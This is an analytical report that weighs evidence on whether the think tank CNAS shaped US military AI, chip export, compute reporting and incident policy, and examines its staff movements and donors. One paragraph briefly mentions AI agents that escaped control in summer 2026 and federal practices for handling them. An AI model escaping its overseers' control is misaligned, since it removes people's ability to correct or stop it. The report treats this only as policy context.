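The strongest evidence of CNAS's influence involves Michael Horowitz, who had been research director of its AI task force. He joined the Defense Department in April 2022, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). A month later he said it was "an opportune time" to revisit the directive on autonomous weapons, Air Force Times (2022) reported. He then led the revision that the Pentagon issued in January 2023, according to Inside Defense.

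A former CNAS researcher helped write this policy, but it's less clear that a CNAS proposal got into it. Scharre had argued in 2016 that a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time can do more damage before anyone corrects it. The revision matches that argument on one detail, an added limit on area. Some revision was also due under the Pentagon's ten-year rule, and Horowitz himself played down the changes.

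The Political Declaration of February 2023 contains the public principles and the emphasis on testing that Horowitz and Scharre had discussed two years earlier. When it was issued, Horowitz was running the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy. His position makes it plausible that he influenced the declaration, but it doesn't prove that he wrote any of it, and many governments and academics had proposed similar principles.

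Most of the evidence suggests that a different think tank, Georgetown's CSET, shaped the chip controls. The Cairo Review says former CSET officials drove Biden's export controls after moving to the White House and the Commerce Department. Saif Khan, a CSET chip researcher, joined the National Security Council and then Commerce, where he helped build the controls, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Peter Harrell of CNAS had also joined the council's staff, as senior director for international economics (CNAS (2021)). He may have had a part in the controls, but that wouldn't connect them to a CNAS proposal. CNAS commentaries criticized the controls in 2023, after they took effect.

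The evidence that CNAS influenced compute reporting is a little stronger. Fist, Depp and Withers sent their licensing proposal to the White House science office in July 2023, and three months later Biden's executive order used a compute threshold. But the order required companies to notify the government, not to get a license, and its threshold was higher than the one they proposed. Other researchers were also recommending compute thresholds that summer.

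### Under Trump

Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials were to explore location checks on advanced chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers had proposed security features for chips in 2024, so CNAS may have influenced the plan. But senators and representatives had introduced the Chip Security Act two months before the plan, and Fist also works at the Institute for Progress, which promotes its own AI policies. The lawmakers and the institute could also claim credit for the provision.

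The plan also had CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. CNAS's detailed proposal for CAISI, which included a $59.2 million budget, came out four months later, so it can't have influenced the plan. In 2024, CNAS had joined the consortium advising CAISI's predecessor, but it was one of more than 200 members.

Later measures are no easier to attribute to CNAS. In October 2026 federal agencies issued practices for handling escaped agents, and the White House told companies to report incidents. Egan and colleagues had recommended better incident response a year earlier, but the agent escapes in summer 2026 are a simpler explanation. Jacob Stokes called for talks with China about AGI in August 2026, after Trump and Xi had told their representatives to set up a channel on AI.

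| CNAS proposal | Policy | Link | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it (2016) | Revised autonomy directive (January 2023) | Horowitz led the revision; one new limit matches | Moderate |
| Public principles and better testing for military AI (2021) | Political Declaration (February 2023) | Horowitz held a relevant Pentagon post | Moderate |
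| Save the power to deny China chips for later (January 2023) | Chip controls (October 2022) | The commentary came afterwards and opposed them | None |
| License models above a compute threshold (July 2023) | Biden's reporting rule (October 2023) | The White House had the filing; the duty and the threshold differ | Weak to moderate |
| Security features in AI chips (2024) | AI Action Plan (July 2025); Chip Security Act (still in Congress) | Similar aim; several other sponsors | Weak to moderate |
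| A lead role and $59.2 million for CAISI (November 2025) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | The proposal came later | None |
| Plans for responding to AI incidents (November 2025) | Incident practices and reporting mandate (October 2026) | General resemblance; real incidents came in between | Weak |
| A hotline as part of an incidents agreement (2021) | US–China channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | General resemblance; the channel's details are unsettled | Weak |

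No row meets the whole test. The two that come closest both depend on the same person.

### Who moved between CNAS and the government?

The day after Joe Biden took office, CNAS (2021) congratulated nine of its experts and alumni and two of its board members on jobs in his administration. They included Colin Kahl, whom Biden had chosen as under secretary of defense for policy, and Ely Ratner, who went from running CNAS's research to advising the secretary of defense. David Cohen, an adjunct, became deputy director of the CIA. The board members were Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, and Avril Haines.

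The list is good evidence that an administration wanted CNAS's staff, but very little of it concerns AI policy. Most of these people had worked on other subjects. Kayla Williams, for instance, ran CNAS's veterans program before she was chosen for a post at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Kahl was still under secretary when the Pentagon revised the autonomy directive, and whoever holds that post must approve any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. He later co-wrote CNAS's 2025 report on AI and nuclear risk. Horowitz announced in July 2023 that he had been promoted to deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve* (2023)).

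Former officials know which proposals an agency could carry out, so their advice tends to be practical. They may also go easy on policies they or their friends wrote. Scharre, who wrote CNAS's analysis of the 2023 directive, had led the drafting of the original, and the revision was the work of his former co-author. His analysis was careful, but it was not a hostile review.

CNAS researchers also testify. In February 2024, for example, Stokes spoke about China's military AI to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Such an invitation shows interest in his views, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on them.

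### Advice that governments ignored or reversed

CNAS's failures are easier to document. Neither Biden nor Congress created a licensing system for frontier models. Biden's reporting rule, the nearest thing to one, lasted about 15 months before Trump revoked it. In January 2023 a CNAS commentary urged Washington to save its leverage over chips, but Washington tightened the controls again that October. Trump later approved H200 sales to China, though Sanders, Egan and Madigan argued against such exports.

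CAISI has shrunk while CNAS authors were asking for it to grow. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office in the same year that Wallin recommended better testing there.

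Some of CNAS's advice also appears not to have been adopted. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues told officials to write policy playbooks. Seven months later, the government hurriedly restricted two Anthropic models, apparently without a playbook. The agreement on autonomous incidents that Horowitz and Scharre proposed almost six years ago, the most developed of their proposals, still doesn't exist.

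The clearest match between a CNAS proposal and a federal policy, the autonomy directive's geographic limit, may not last. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who counted the limit among the existing safeguards. He warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American troops, leading that country to expel them. If the new version drops the limit, the match will have lasted less than four years.

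CNAS has also lost some access. In February 2026 Hegseth cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, including two at CNAS, according to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) in *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026). The department said the programs no longer met its standards for "rigor, realism, and mission relevance". CSIS lost four fellowships and Brookings two, so the cuts did not single out CNAS.

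### Who pays?

CNAS publishes a list of its donors, sorted by gift size. These are some of the institutions that gave between October 2023 and September 2024.

| Amount | Technology firms | Defense contractors | Governments | Foundations and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Amazon, Microsoft | Northrop Grumman | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Carnegie Corporation, Open Philanthropy, Smith Richardson Foundation |
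| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google | | US European Command's Russia initiative | |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Semiconductor Industry Association | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX | Japan's embassy, Taiwan's office in the US, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | CSET |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | Intel, Palantir | Anduril, BAE Systems | | Longview's nuclear weapons policy fund |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | Apple, Scale AI | General Dynamics, L3Harris | South Korea's foreign ministry, Norway's defense ministry, NATO | Effective Institutions Project |

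The technology firms in the table gave at least $1.8 million and the defense contractors at least $950,000, counting each donation at the bottom of its range. The totals could be much higher because the top category has no upper limit. Northrop Grumman is a long-standing donor and was also in the top category in fiscal 2020, according to InfluenceWatch. Some CNAS authors also donate, including Richard Danzig, who gave between $5,000 and $9,999.

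The main funder of CNAS's AI work is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded it, and much of its money comes from their foundation, Good Ventures. It has made two large three-year grants to CNAS for AI policy and governance, one of $5,149,398 in July 2022 (Good Ventures) and a later one of $8,324,325 (Good Ventures). Spread evenly, the later grant comes to almost $2.8 million a year, about a fifth of CNAS's total revenue in 2024.

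Open Philanthropy had made smaller grants before, including $400,352 in September 2018 for Danzig to take his ideas about technological risk to American officials and to security leaders abroad. In October 2020 it gave $116,744 for Scharre's projects on AI and security (Open Philanthropy). Another $101,187 went to a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI (Open Philanthropy). It also made an undated planning grant of $24,350 (Open Philanthropy). The six grants total about $14.1 million, roughly equal to CNAS's income from all sources in 2024.

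Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave CNAS $256,774 in two grants in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings. Founders Pledge isn't on CNAS's donor list for October 2023 to September 2024. The grants may have fallen outside those dates or arrived under another name.

### Does the money affect the findings?

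Critics worry about two somewhat conflicting kinds of bias. One is toward catastrophic risk. Crozier reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (September 2026) that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. CNAS has a similar connection, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Anthropic's head of global affairs is a CNAS adjunct. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the 2023–24 donor list, but Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

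The other suspected bias is toward military competition, which benefits companies that sell weapons. According to Wikipedia's entry on CNAS, the watchdog group Revolving Door Project says CNAS has repeatedly broken its own ethics policy. The group cites Taiwan, which gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in the fiscal years before a 2020 report that urged Washington to strengthen ties with Taiwan.

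CNAS says it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its publications. Under its donor policy, it accepts each gift in a letter stating that it retains full control of any content the gift pays for. It names its donors every year, with occasional exceptions for individuals who want to stay anonymous. In return for their money, corporate partners receive private briefings, access to experts and "interaction with our research programs" (CNAS).

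The Taiwan example suggests donor influence, but only weakly, because many people in Washington whom Taiwan had never paid also wanted closer ties with it in 2020. To show influence, a critic would need more evidence, such as a draft that changed after a donor saw it.

Chips are a better test because CNAS's donors want different chip policies. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave CNAS money in the year it published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed controls that Nvidia publicly opposes. CNAS authors later argued against selling chips to China, partly because American AI companies needed the chips. That displeased Nvidia but suited Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which buy huge numbers of chips. Almost any conclusion about chips will please one donor and annoy another, so a match between a finding and a donor's interests is weak evidence that the donor influenced the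 finding.

The link between Open Philanthropy's money and CNAS's topics is well documented. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that its August 2017 grant "allowed Dr. Danzig to produce Technology Roulette". CNAS launched its AI safety and stability project in August 2022, a month after the first large grant, and credits Coefficient Giving with making the project possible. Without that money, CNAS would probably have published much less about AI catastrophes.

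The timing doesn't always fit this explanation. The grant for the working group on confidence-building dates from September 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, months after Horowitz and Scharre published their report on the subject, so the funder was backing an idea that CNAS authors already had. The project that began in 2022 has since added preserving American advantage to its aims and kept the same funder, so a donor's concern about catastrophe hasn't stopped CNAS from writing about competition.

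There seems to be no public evidence that a funder changed or dictated a finding in CNAS's AI work. But a funder can also affect what people read by choosing which researchers to support. Suppose ten researchers think AI catastrophes are a serious danger, ten think the fear is overblown, and a foundation pays only the first ten to write. Officials would hear mostly from one side even if every report were honest. CNAS's written guarantee doesn't prevent this kind of selection, because it covers only the content of each report.
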